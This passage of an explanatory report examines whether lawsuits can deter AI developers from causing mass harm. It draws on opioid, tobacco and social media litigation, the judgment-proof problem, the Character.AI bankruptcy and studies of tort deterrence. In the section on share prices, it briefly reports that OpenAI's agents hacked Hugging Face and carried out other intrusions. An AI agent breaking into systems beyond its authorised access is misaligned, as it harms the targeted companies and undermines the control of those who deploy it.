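American states and cities have already sued companies for harm spread across a whole population. Their largest effort was over opioids, a class of drugs that includes heroin, fentanyl and prescription painkillers such as oxycodone. In 1996 Purdue Pharma launched OxyContin, a slow-release oxycodone pill, and its salespeople told doctors that patients were less likely to abuse it than other opioids. Many people became addicted to OxyContin or similar pills, and some later moved to heroin and fentanyl.

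The opioid suits have produced more than $50 billion in settlements, so companies sometimes do pay for diffuse harm. But that sum is a few percent of the estimated harm, and the largest settlements came after most of the deaths.

### Why the patients lost

Patients and bereaved families began suing Purdue around 2000, and most failed. Purdue could usually point to something the claimant had done, such as crushing the pills to defeat the slow-release coating or taking them without a prescription. In *Price v. Purdue Pharma* (2006), Mississippi's Supreme Court ruled against a man who had obtained OxyContin by deceiving several doctors, because a claimant cannot recover for an injury that results from his own unlawful act.

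Patients who had followed their prescriptions faced a different defense. A drug company normally meets its duty to warn by warning the doctor, so Purdue could argue that the doctor had known the risks and chosen to prescribe the drug. Class actions did not help, because each patient had a different medical history.

### Governments as claimants

Governments sued to recover their own spending on ambulances, addiction treatment, jails and foster care, so Purdue could not defeat those claims by blaming one patient for misusing the drug. West Virginia sued Purdue in 2001 and settled three years later for $10 million, a small sum for a drug that was bringing in more than $1 billion a year.

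Chicago and two California counties sued several opioid manufacturers in 2014, and hundreds of other governments followed. In December 2017 a panel of federal judges sent the federal cases to Judge Dan Polster in Cleveland, Ohio. In this procedure, called multidistrict litigation, one judge handles the preliminary stages of similar suits from around the country and usually arranges a few test trials. More than 3,000 suits reached him. The defendants also included the wholesalers that shipped the pills and the pharmacies that sold them.

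Federal law requires companies to report their shipments of these drugs to the Drug Enforcement Administration, and Polster made the agency share its data with the claimants. The records covered about 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills shipped between 2006 and 2012. A county could use them to show how many pills each company had sent to each local pharmacy, without having to connect a particular pill to a particular death.

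| Date | Event | Payment period |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Purdue launches OxyContin | |
| 2001 | West Virginia sues Purdue, which settles in 2004 for $10m | 4 years |
| 2007 | A Purdue affiliate pleads guilty to misleading marketing and pays about $600m | |
| 2014 | Chicago and two California counties sue manufacturers | |
| December 2017 | The federal cases go to Cleveland | |
| September 2019 | Purdue files for bankruptcy | |
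| February 2022 | McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen, the three largest wholesalers, settle for up to $21bn | 18 years |
| February 2022 | Johnson & Johnson settles for up to $5bn | Up to 9 years |
| 2022–23 | Teva, Allergan, CVS, Walgreens and Walmart settle for about $20bn | Up to 15 years |
| May 2026 | The $7.4bn settlement with Purdue and its owners takes effect | 15 years |

Companies settled partly because they could not afford to fight every suit. Two pharmacy benefit managers, which run drug coverage for insurers, complained that Polster was making them "settle for enormous sums or litigate for years," according to Law360's *PBMs Hammer Opioid Judge In Last-Ditch Gambit At 6th Circ*. Law360's *Courts On Health Insurer Antitrust Row, Opioid MDL And More* reports that the federal appeals court above him later overturned a ruling that had allowed hundreds of claims against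 two such companies.

### The share of the harm recovered

The national settlements in the table total about $53 billion. Legal Newsline's *After $80B in settlements, Ohio's top court just rejected the central premise* (2024) puts the total at about $80 billion, but that figure is a journalist's estimate.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted about 806,000 opioid overdose deaths from 1999 to 2023. The settlements come to about $66,000 per death on the lower total and $99,000 on the higher one, although very little of the money goes to the families. The White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that the crisis cost more than $2.5 trillion from 2015 to 2018 alone. The companies have agreed to pay between 2% and 3% of that amount.

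That comparison is somewhat unfair to the companies, because many of the deaths involved only heroin or illegal fentanyl. Prescription opioids were involved in nearly 280,000 of the roughly 645,000 opioid deaths between 1999 and 2021, or 43%. If the companies were responsible for 43% of the $2.5 trillion, the lower total would cover about 5% of their share. Their share may be smaller still, since some people who died with prescription opioids in their blood had also taken fentanyl.

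The economic estimates also put a value on lost life and lost quality of life, which made up over 85% of the CDC's figure of about $1 trillion for 2017. The remaining costs, such as health care, policing and lost work, came to roughly $150 billion that year. On the lower total, the settlements would pay for about four months of these remaining costs.

In the earlier example, the developer would buy the $4 million safeguard only if it expected to pay for at least 40% of the harm. If it expected to pay for 5%, the safeguard would save it only $500,000 in damages, so it would leave the safeguard out.

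### Why courts split on public nuisance

Most of the governments relied on public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public. Traditional examples are blocking a road and polluting a river. A government can ask the court to order the defendant to end the nuisance or pay to end it, a remedy called abatement. The government does not have to prove that the product was defective or add up individual victims' injuries.

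Business groups and defence lawyers object that public nuisance claims let claimants avoid the limits on product liability. Alexander (2025), in *Fourth Circuit Revives Problematic Public Nuisance Claim*, points out that the Restatement (Third) describes nuisance as poorly suited to harm from products. The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), which campaigns against broad corporate liability, complains that claimants have used nuisance to press for settlements over issues ranging from climate change to car thefts.

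Oklahoma's Supreme Court largely agreed with the objection in *State ex rel. Hunter v. Johnson & Johnson* (2021) and threw out a $465 million judgment. The court reasoned that the company no longer controlled its pills once it had sold them, that an injury from a lawful product affects private rights even when many people suffer it, and that a manufacturer could otherwise remain liable forever. Johnson & Johnson had sold only about 3% of the prescription opioids in Oklahoma, yet the trial judge had ordered it to fund the state's entire response to the opioid crisis for a year.

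The Ohio Supreme Court's decision in *In re National Prescription Opiate Litigation* (2024) rested on a statute instead. Ohio's legislature had abolished common-law product liability claims, and the court held that this covered every nuisance claim arising from the sale of a product. The counties argued that the statute abolished only some nuisance claims, but the court said they had ignored the word "also" in its definition, according to the law firm Dechert (2024). The ruling threatened a $650 million judgment that two counties had won against CVS, Walgreens and Walmart, according to ABC News' *Ohio Supreme Court sides with pharmacies in appeal*. It offers little guidance to courts in states without such a statute.

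The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reached the opposite result for West Virginia, where a trial judge had ruled for the three big wholesalers in 2022. It asked the state's high court whether distributing opioids could be a public nuisance, but that court declined to answer in May 2025, Dechert reports. The Fourth Circuit then had to predict the answer, and it revived the case in *City of Huntington, West Virginia v. Amerisourcebergen Drug Corporation* (2025). It also predicted that the state would let a court order payments to clean up the resulting harm, as Virginia Lawyers Weekly (2025) explains. The wholesalers could have to fund a $2.5 billion plan, according to JURIST's *Federal appeals court resurrects West Virginia opioid lawsuit* (2025).

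Maryland's Supreme Court ruled the other way in 2026. A Baltimore jury had awarded the city $266 million against two wholesalers, which the trial judge cut to $153 million. The Supreme Court vacated the judgment, relying on its recent decision in a case from Anne Arundel County. A former federal judge quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *Maryland Supreme Court vacates Baltimore’s $153 million opioid verdict, sends case back* reads that decision as holding that Maryland law gives the city no such claim and that federal law would override it anyway. He expects Baltimore to keep the money from companies that settled and get nothing from the two that went to trial.

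Pennsylvania's Supreme Court has agreed to decide whether Philadelphia can bring a nuisance suit against CVS and other pharmacies (Law360's *Pa. Justices To Hear Philly's Suit Over Opioid-Spurred Crime*). All of these rulings except Oklahoma's came after most of the big settlements. The companies settled when they could not predict how the appeals would go, and a defendant facing a similar suit today has a stronger reason to wait for an appellate ruling before settling.

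### The Purdue bankruptcy

Purdue filed for bankruptcy in September 2019, which paused the suits against it. A bankruptcy court can ordinarily free a bankrupt company from its debts. The company's owners, members of the Sackler family, wanted the same protection without going bankrupt. The court approved a plan in 2021 that would give it to them in exchange for $4.3 billion, paid over nine years. Nobody would be able to sue them over opioids again, not even people who had never agreed to the deal. Eight states and the District of Columbia appealed, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Announces Purdue Pharma to Dissolve Today* (2026).

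The Sacklers later raised their offer to about $6 billion, but in *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024) the US Supreme Court rejected the plan five to four. Justice Neil Gorsuch held that bankruptcy law does not let a court release claims against people who are not bankrupt without the claimants' consent. He noted that the family had taken about $11 billion out of Purdue in the years before the bankruptcy. MS NOW's *Supreme Court rules against controversial Purdue Pharma bankruptcy* reports that Justice Brett Kavanaugh called the decision devastating for more than 100,000 victims and their families. Many victims had supported the plan because they saw no other way to get paid.

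Kavanaugh's fear that the money would disappear has not come true. The plan that took effect on 1 May 2026 totals $7.4 billion, and only creditors who agree give up their claims against the family. The Sacklers paid $1.5 billion that day and owe another $1.4 billion by May 2029, and Purdue paid about $900 million. These payments make up roughly half of the total, and the rest is due over the remaining years of the 15-year plan.

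Purdue has closed. Its factories now belong to Knoa Pharma, a company owned by a nonprofit foundation. Knoa cannot advertise opioids or lobby, and its surplus revenue goes towards addressing the opioid crisis, according to the New York Attorney General's *Attorney General James Announces Shutdown of Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma*. Purdue and the Sacklers must also publish more than 30 million documents.

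Victims receive relatively little. The plan sets aside $865 million for individual claimants, who have complained about the hurdles to payment, according to Finance News Network's *Purdue Pharma Re-emerges as Nonprofit Entity*. If 100,000 claimants qualified, the average payment would be $8,650. By contrast, California alone expects more than $440 million from the plan, which would bring its total from all opioid settlements to $4.65 billion (KTVU's *$7.4 billion Purdue Pharma, Sackler family opioid settlement now in effect*).

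### Did the money deter anyone?

Purdue's own history is discouraging. The 2007 guilty plea cost the company about $600 million and should have warned it about its marketing. In 2020 it pleaded guilty to further federal crimes, including misleading regulators and paying doctors kickbacks, committed mostly in the decade after the first plea. The prospect of liability clearly affected the owners, but they responded by moving money out of the company.

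American pharmacies dispensed about 81 opioid prescriptions per 100 people in 2012 and about 43 in 2020. This decline started five years before the main wave of suits and ten years before the national settlements, so the settlement payments cannot have caused it. New prescribing guidelines, state databases that let doctors see a patient's other prescriptions, and criminal cases against doctors are more likely causes. Fear of lawsuits may have contributed in the later years, as the suits multiplied.

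Delay also weakens the incentive. If the wholesalers pay their $21 billion in 18 equal annual instalments and discount future money at 5% a year, the settlement costs them about $14.3 billion in present value on the day of the first payment. At the same rate, someone deciding in 1996 how to launch a drug would value a dollar payable 30 years later at 23 cents.

The settlements changed some conduct directly through enforceable promises. The wholesalers must pool their shipment data in an independent clearinghouse so that a pharmacy refused by one cannot order from another unnoticed. Johnson & Johnson had to stay out of the opioid business. Governments must spend at least 85% of the money from these companies on dealing with the crisis. The settlements may also make other drug companies more cautious, but it is too early to measure that. The evidence is stronger that the litigation paid for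 treatment and imposed new rules on companies after the damage was done.

### Tobacco and social media

The opioid suits followed a strategy that had worked against cigarette companies. Juries had tended to blame smokers for smoking, so in the 1990s states sued to recover what they spent on treating sick smokers. In 1998 the four largest manufacturers settled with 46 states, agreeing to pay about $206 billion over the first 25 years and to keep paying after that. The other four states had already settled separately.

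The tobacco payments depend on how many cigarettes the companies sell, so they work much like a tax. The manufacturers raised prices by about 45 cents a pack almost at once, which discouraged smoking even though the suits concerned past harm. Smoking fell over the following years, but cigarette taxes and bans on indoor smoking also contributed. The settlement let states spend the money as they liked, and most of it went to things other than tobacco prevention. The 85% rule in the opioid settlements was a response to this.

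The social media litigation has moved faster. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had negligently harmed a young woman identified as KGM. It awarded $3 million in compensatory and $3 million in punitive damages. Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused in June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). Meta appealed in July, and ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that YouTube did too.

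New Mexico won larger sums from Meta. In March a jury ordered the company to pay $375 million for breaking the state's consumer protection law. In August, in a separate trial over public nuisance, a judge ordered it to pay another $567 million into a five-year fund (KANW's *New Mexico judge orders Meta to pay $567M* (2026)). He compared Meta's platforms to factories, which makes the claim look more like a traditional nuisance suit over pollution (ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026)). Meta said it would appeal both rulings. Its share price fell about half a percent the next morning and recovered most of that during the day (WTOP News' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026)).

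Later that month, Meta agreed to pay nearly every state a total of up to $17 billion over ten years. Meta puts the figure at $18 billion, which apparently includes a separate award for Texas. The settlement also limits how long minors can use Facebook and Instagram by default, blocks their access at night and provides for an independent auditor. A federal judge approved it within hours, according to WYSO's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026), a report by NPR. Nora Freeman Engstrom, a Stanford law professor, told NPR that the sum was "hardly a body blow". Spread evenly, it comes to $1.7 billion a year, less than 3% of Meta's 2025 profit. But Meta recorded about $10 billion in legal expenses from the deal in a single quarter, and its operating income fell to $13 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta hit with $25-billion penalty for misleading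 Facebook users about data privacy* (2026).

About 30% of the money depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar protections and together paying a matching amount, according to The Korea Times' *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). Some of Meta's limits also become stricter if its rivals join. AI developers often raise the problem that a company that adds safeguards alone may lose customers to one that does not, and these terms are an unusual attempt to solve it. They also give the states a reason to pursue Meta's rivals.

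No appellate court has ruled on the KGM verdict. In November, Snap settled with two teenagers before opening statements in the next Los Angeles trial; the other companies had already settled with them. *Snapchat settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reports that the first school district chosen for a test trial has also settled with every company.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

The opioid cases resemble AI cases most closely in that the supplier knows about misuse. Opioid wholesalers had records of suspiciously large orders, and AI developers have test results and conversation logs. The Oklahoma court's objection about control is weak when the developer hosts the model, but it still helps a developer that publishes its model's weights.

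The comparison with AI is weaker for intermediaries. Federal law gives everyone who handles opioids, from the factory to the pharmacy, a specific duty, and it requires wholesalers to report suspicious orders. The West Virginia appeal depended partly on how the wholesalers' conduct interacted with that of others in this closed system. Cloud providers and companies that deploy AI models have few comparable duties. No public agency records every request to a model, so a state suing over AI-assisted fraud would have no equivalent of the shipment data that made the opioid cases provable.

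Regulation can also work against claimants, as the former Baltimore solicitor's reading of Maryland law suggests. When federal rules already govern a product, a defendant can argue that those rules displace state nuisance law. AI developers have less federal regulation to cite, so unless Congress legislates, they are less able to make this argument.

California has already brought a nuisance suit against OpenAI, and a precedent helps its case. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a state appeals court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. Promotion was central to that ruling, however. Purdue also promoted its product, telling doctors that its pills were safer than they really were, but OpenAI did not advertise its agents' ability to break into other companies' computers.

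Taxpayers normally bear the cost of emergency services unless a statute provides otherwise. The opioid claimants largely avoided this rule, but a government suing after one sudden attack would face it. In *City of Flagstaff v. Atchison, Topeka & Santa Fe Railway* (1983), a city evacuated residents after a train carrying dangerous gas derailed, and a federal appeals court refused to make the railway pay for the emergency services. In *Cincinnati v. Beretta* (2002), Ohio's Supreme Court let a city pursue gun manufacturers for similar costs because the alleged misconduct was persistent, and it distinguished the Flagstaff derailment as a single disaster. Under that distinction, a government would probably have a stronger claim if a model helped thousands of criminals defraud people over several years than if it helped one person release a pathogen.

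Abatement also applies only to harm that is continuing. A judge can order a company to fund treatment for people who are still addicted, or to fix a model that is still enabling fraud. Once an epidemic has passed, a nuisance claim could at most pay for its lingering effects, and compensation for the deaths would have to come from ordinary tort suits. For the gravest harms, public nuisance therefore loses much of its advantage over individual claims.

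Internal documents could matter as much in AI lawsuits as they did in opioid lawsuits, and some AI developers publish theirs before anyone sues. But The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026) notes that settling before a trial keeps internal material out of public view and spares executives from testifying. Purdue's documents are becoming public only because the states made publication a condition of settling.

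The largest difference is timing. About 80% of the opioid deaths recorded through 2023 had already happened by the end of 2021, before the first national settlements took effect. Even so, the harm was slow enough that regulators, doctors and eventually courts could respond while it was still growing. Patients' lawsuits in the early 2000s gave an early warning, although they failed. A sudden biological attack could kill its victims within months, too quickly for litigation at the pace of the opioid cases to limit the damage. The prospect of a lawsuit would have to deter the developer beforehand, and judging by the opioid cases, the developer could expect to pay for only a small fraction of the harm, after a long delay.

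## Harms larger than the developer can pay

Most of the companies in the opioid litigation could afford their settlements, but Purdue could not, and its creditors had to divide what was left. A developer whose model killed a very large number of people would probably also be "judgment-proof", the legal term for a defendant that cannot pay the damages a court could award. This undermines the third premise, that the developer can pay.

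### How limited assets weaken deterrence

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes how defendants behave when they could cause more harm than they can pay for. A person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm acts as if the harm were only $30,000, because he cannot lose more than he has. Companies face the same incentive. An electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage and then spend too little on running it safely.

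Write x for the amount a firm spends on care, p(x) for the probability of an accident at that level of care, and L for the loss if the accident happens. The best level of care for society minimises

x + p(x) × L.

A firm under strict liability can pay no more than its assets, A, so it minimises

x + p(x) × min(L, A),

where min(L, A) is the smaller of the loss and the assets. Once L exceeds A, it drops out of the firm's calculation. The firm takes the same care whether its model could cause a loss of twice its assets or a hundred times its assets.

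Suppose a $500 million safeguard would halve a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $2 trillion loss. Lowering the probability by 0.05 percentage points saves society $1 billion in expectation, so the safeguard is worth buying. But a firm with $100 billion in assets can lose only $100 billion, so the safeguard saves it just $50 million in expectation, and the firm declines to buy it. A firm would need more than $1 trillion in assets for the safeguard to save it more than it costs.

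| Firm's assets | Expected saving to the firm | Buys the $500m safeguard? |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $5,000 | No |
| $100 billion | $50 million | No |
| $852 billion | $426 million | No |
| $1.25 trillion | $625 million | Yes |
| $1.4 trillion | $700 million | Yes |

Developers have even less incentive to adopt safeguards that make a disaster smaller without making it less likely. Better monitoring might let a developer cut off an attacker early and reduce the loss from $2 trillion to $500 billion. If the odds of the disaster are 1 in 1,000, that reduction is worth $1.5 billion to society but nothing to a firm with $100 billion, which would be ruined either way.

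The same firm will also release models that it should hold back. Without a safeguard, the model's expected harm is $2 billion, but the firm expects to pay only $100 million, so it will release the model if it can earn more than $100 million from it.

Shavell found that limited assets reduce care less under negligence than under strict liability, because a firm that takes reasonable care owes nothing under negligence. In this example, the firm compares the safeguard's $500 million price with the whole 1-in-1,000 chance of losing its assets. It therefore buys the safeguard once its assets exceed $500 billion, half the threshold under strict liability. This assumes that victims could prove that the missing safeguard caused the disaster.

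Shavell treated care as effort rather than spending. *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a later paper, finds that strict liability produces more care than negligence when care costs money, as AI safeguards do. That result does not hold in this example, because subtracting the safeguard's price from the firm's assets lowers the strict liability threshold by only about $500 million and leaves the negligence threshold unchanged. The example therefore somewhat supports Ramakrishnan's preference for negligence over Weil's for strict liability, at least for firms worth between $500 billion and $1 trillion.

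### Large and small developers

AI developers were worth much less in 2024, when Weil wrote that damages for a million deaths would bankrupt the responsible company. Investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion that October. They valued it at $852 billion in March 2026 and $1.25 trillion in November, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). With valuation as a rough measure of A, the safeguard would have saved OpenAI about $79 million in 2024, $426 million in March 2026 and $625 million in November, and only the November saving exceeds the safeguard's price.

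Potential investors in Anthropic's planned share offering have discussed a similar valuation of $1.2 to $1.3 trillion, according to Інше ТВ's *ШІ-гіганта OpenAI оцінили у $1,25 трлн* (2026). The largest developers therefore have much more to lose from lawsuits than writers on AI liability had reason to assume in 2023 and 2024.

A developer's size makes lawsuits a stronger deterrent only if victims can win and prove their losses. The opioid companies may have paid for about 5% of the harm they were responsible for. At that rate, a $2 trillion disaster would cost OpenAI $100 billion, and OpenAI would decline the safeguard, as the smaller firm did. It would buy the safeguard only if it expected victims to recover at least half of their losses.

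Liability gives small developers almost no incentive to take precautions. A start-up with $10 million would save $5,000 in expected damages by buying the $500 million safeguard, even if it could raise the money. In Shavell's model, a party with few enough assets takes no care under strict liability.

Open-weight models make this problem worse. A wealthy company such as Meta still has assets to lose if it publishes a model's weights, although it would have the legal defences described earlier. But someone else, who may be a hobbyist with no assets worth seizing, can publish an altered version without the safeguards. Liability could even push risky work towards such people, because they can skip the safeguards that a larger rival has to pay for.

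A legislature could require developers to hold a minimum level of assets or buy insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such rules can also shut out parties that have few assets but whose activities are worthwhile.

### The cost of a million deaths

The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at $14.2 million in 2025 prices. This figure, called the value of a statistical life, reflects what people will pay to reduce small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death.

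At $14.2 million per death, a million deaths would cost $14.2 trillion, about 11 times OpenAI's November valuation. That valuation would cover about 88,000 deaths, and a firm with $100 billion could cover about 7,000.

In most states, damages for a death mainly compensate relatives for losses such as income and companionship. Courts don't award the value of a statistical life, which is often much higher. Even an average award of $1.25 million would total $1.25 trillion for a million deaths, which is everything OpenAI was worth.

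OpenAI also could not pay out its $1.25 trillion valuation. A valuation applies the price investors paid for a small stake to the whole company, and those investors are mostly buying future profit. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* reports third-quarter revenue of about $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. If one of OpenAI's models contributed to a million deaths, customers might leave and governments might shut its models down. The expected profits would disappear, and selling the company would raise only a fraction of its former value.

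The valuation is therefore a better guide to deterrence than to compensation, because shareholders can fear losing $1.25 trillion even if victims could never collect it.

### Assets, shareholders, bankruptcy and courts

A damages award might go unpaid for several reasons, which call for different remedies even though writers often group them together. The simplest reason is that the company does not have enough assets to pay. If it had more assets or were insured, victims could collect more and the company would have more reason to take care.

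Sometimes a company can't pay for the harm it caused, but its shareholders could. Under limited liability, victims can normally collect from the company's assets but not from its owners' other assets. A group worth $2 trillion could train its models in a subsidiary with $5 billion, and victims might be able to reach only the $5 billion. Courts occasionally "pierce the corporate veil" and make the owners pay, usually when the owners have abused the company's separate legal status. Shavell suggests that extending liability to owners can reduce risk if they have assets of their own and can control what the company does. It would reduce risk less at a company with thousands of small, passive shareholders.

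When a developer's assets do not cover its debts, bankruptcy law determines who gets paid. Lenders who hold collateral can take its value first, ahead of injured people, who usually rank as unsecured creditors. Suppose a developer owns data centres worth $100 billion and has borrowed $60 billion against them. At most $40 billion is left for the victims and other creditors. The loan also weakens deterrence, because the shareholders have only $40 billion to lose. The $500 million safeguard would save them $20 million instead of $50 million.

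Weil points out that nobody could sue over human extinction, and that a smaller catastrophe could still stop the legal system from functioning. It would then make no difference how much money the developer had, whether it was insured, or whether its shareholders had to pay. Weil therefore proposes making developers pay for this risk before such a disaster, through punitive damages after smaller accidents.

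### The Character Technologies bankruptcy

Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI and the defendant in *Garcia*, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells itself. The company estimated its assets and liabilities at $50 million to $100 million each, according to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*. Three years earlier, investors had valued it at $1 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai’s assets*.

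Lawsuits were only part of the cause of Character.AI's bankruptcy. The company blamed legal expenses and the cost of computing power and AI specialists, and said it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures that the news site 404 Media took from the chief executive's court declaration. Revenue peaked at $5.3 million a month, while computing alone cost about $7 million a month between January and August 2026, so the company would have lost money even without the lawsuits.

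Character Technologies looked for a buyer or investor before its bankruptcy, but lawsuits and regulatory risks put them off, the Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Disney наняла сотрудников Character.AI и хочет получить её технологии* (2026). Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's technology, and required the deal to go through bankruptcy. Business Standard's *Disney offers jobs to Character.AI staff after chatbot startup's bankruptcy* reports that Disney cited the company's shrinking cash and mounting legal risks.

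Bankruptcy suits a buyer in Disney's position because the court can sell assets "free and clear" of claims against the seller. The seller asked for a sale on those terms in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). An injured user could then seek compensation from the old company, including from the sale proceeds, but generally not from the technology's new owner.

Much of the company's value had already left with its staff. Disney hired 66 of the 86 employees and expects to pay them $180 million over three years, according to Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda*. That money, nine times the price of the licence, goes to the employees rather than the creditors. State attorneys general complained that the hiring had put other bidders at a disadvantage. The judge let the sale process continue but postponed a decision on the releases from liability that Disney and the former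 employees had negotiated.

The company announced the winning bids on 2 December. According to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*, Smirks and Pangs, a new company backed by a venture fund, would buy the app and the continuing business for $24.7 million in cash, and Disney would get its licence for $20 million. Both sales still needed the judge's approval. A hearing was due on 7 December, but the attorneys general asked to postpone it by a week (Geoghegan, 2026, *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing*).

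It is still unclear what injured claimants will receive. Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle several families' lawsuits in early 2026, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, but other claims and the states' investigations remain. The two sales would bring in $44.7 million in cash. If that were all that was available and creditors were owed $100 million, dividing it proportionally would pay them about 45 cents on the dollar, before deducting bankruptcy costs and any secured debts. Seven awards the size of the $6 million verdict for KGM in the social media litigation would use up nearly all the cash.

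Families with a valid claim against Google are much more likely to collect damages, because Google can pay. The other families must rely on a company once valued at $1 billion, which may struggle to pay for a handful of serious injuries.

### Reputation, share prices and executives

Developers also have reasons other than damages to avoid a disaster. Customers would leave, the share price would collapse, and executives could lose their careers or go to prison. If these fears are strong enough, a developer might take more care than it would if it risked only its assets.

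Reputation and the share price cannot extend deterrence beyond the developer's assets, A, however, because the losses fall on those same assets. Shareholders in a $100 billion company can lose its value to a court judgment or to departing customers, but their combined losses from both cannot exceed $100 billion. These pressures help most when a lawsuit would fail for lack of proof, since the public may blame a developer that a court would not hold liable. They bring the developer closer to behaving as though it would lose everything it has.

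Losses in a company's value before any lawsuit also reduce how much liability adds to the incentive for safety. If a disaster would destroy 80% of OpenAI's $1.25 trillion value before anyone sued, the risk of that loss would make the safeguard worth $500 million to shareholders even without liability. Damages could take only the remaining $250 billion, which would add $125 million to the safeguard's value.

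It is also uncertain whether investors would punish a developer for taking risks. OpenAI's valuation rose by 47% between March and November 2026, although its agents had hacked Hugging Face in July and other intrusions had come to light. The company had to accept less than the $1.4 trillion it first sought, but Bloomberg, as relayed by Інше ТВ, attributes the change in mood to a slump in AI shares and worries about spending on infrastructure. The valuation might have risen further without the intrusions, and investors would surely react more strongly to mass deaths. But developers had little reason in 2026 to expect that investors would punish them much for warning signs.

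Executives' personal exposure is a better objection because it can go beyond A, the company's assets, to include their outside savings and their liberty. The savings add little, because a founder's fortune is usually held mostly in the company's shares, and companies often insure their executives or agree to cover their legal costs. Prison could add more. Shavell suggests criminal penalties for people whom the loss of their assets would not deter, though he adds that these penalties are costly for society to impose. They would also usually require proof of a guilty state of mind, which may be hard to find.

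An executive might also die in an epidemic that his company's model helped to start. This gives him a reason to be cautious no matter how little the company could pay in damages, and even if no court survived to award them. But if he considered only his own interests, he would weigh the profit from releasing the model against the danger to himself and his family, and ignore the danger to everyone else.

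## Whether companies change what they do when they can be sued

A developer that expects to lose in court, and has the money to pay, might still not spend more on safety. Its managers might underestimate the risk, or find a cheaper way to reduce liability than adding safeguards, such as not writing down worrying test results. The fourth premise is that the developer responds by taking care. Researchers have tested similar claims about behaviour on students and in older industries, with mixed results.

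### Experiments on individuals

Cardi, Penfield and Yoon (2012), in *Does Tort Law Deter Individuals?*, asked more than 700 first-year law students how likely they were to do various risky things, such as lending house guests a boat without life jackets. Each student received one of four versions of the survey at random: one said the acts had no legal consequences, one said they could lead to a criminal fine, one said they could lead to a suit for damages, and one did not describe the law. The threat of a criminal fine made students much less willing to take the risks, but the threat of a suit made no significant difference.

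John Goldberg, a Harvard law professor, suspects that the wording explains the result. In a review for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, he notes that students in the lawsuit group read that there were no "laws or rules against" the acts, only that they might have to pay for any injury. That describes a fee for permitted conduct, whereas negligence law forbids carelessness. His criticism is fair, but it poses a problem for the economic case for liability, which treats damages as this kind of fee.

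The survey also measured what students said they would do. A company has lawyers, insurers and a safety budget, and may respond quite differently.

Liability may deter less when several parties share it. In *Incentivized Torts*, Dillbary, Metcalf and Stoddard (2021) ran laboratory experiments with more than 200 people. When a group shared the liability, people could be as likely to commit a tort as when they faced no liability, and they had a reason to act alongside as many others as possible. AI developers and deployers may also share liability, although they can agree by contract who pays.

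### The "uneasy case" against product liability

The best-known sceptical argument comes from two economists who helped to develop the theory of deterrence. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, reason that customers avoid products they think dangerous and that regulators already require many safety measures. Liability should therefore get credit only for the safety it adds. It is also expensive: for every dollar that reaches a victim, the two sides together spend more than a dollar on legal costs. They conclude that letting customers sue is often not worthwhile for widely sold products. They rely on studies of three industries:

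- Small aircraft: manufacturers' liability costs rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986, but the rate of fatal accidents fell more slowly than it had before.
- Cars: John Graham found no measurable effect of liability on road deaths between 1950 and 1988. He also studied five specific hazards, including the Ford Pinto's fuel tank, and concluded that liability had never been necessary for the improvement, though it had sometimes hastened it.
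- A childhood vaccine: suits over the vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus rose from about two a year in 1978–80 to 217 a year in 1985–87, and its safety did not change.

Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, reply that a few studies with rough data cannot justify abolishing a body of law. Two of the three industries are also unusual. The technology that keeps an aircraft flying is largely the technology that stops it from crashing, so its manufacturer has to get it right even without the threat of lawsuits. Vaccine manufacturers have few alternative designs because of biology and regulation. Goldberg and Zipursky prefer a 1983 study by George Eads and Peter Reuter, who interviewed executives at large companies and found that product liability influenced design decisions more than regulation or reputation did. But the executives often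 could not tell what the courts wanted them to change.

Goldberg and Zipursky also doubt that anyone can isolate the effect of liability by subtracting the effects of customers and regulators. A lawsuit can uncover documents that become a news story, which alarms customers and attracts regulators. Without lawsuits, pressure from customers and regulators would probably be weaker. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge this possibility but give it little weight.

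Neither side had strong evidence. A later Jotwell review said the answer to whether tort law deters is "maddeningly inconclusive". The study it reviewed, by Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black, found that preventable injuries in hospitals became more common after states capped damages for medical malpractice. That is better evidence for deterrence than the executives' opinions, but it is about doctors, who are very different from AI developers.

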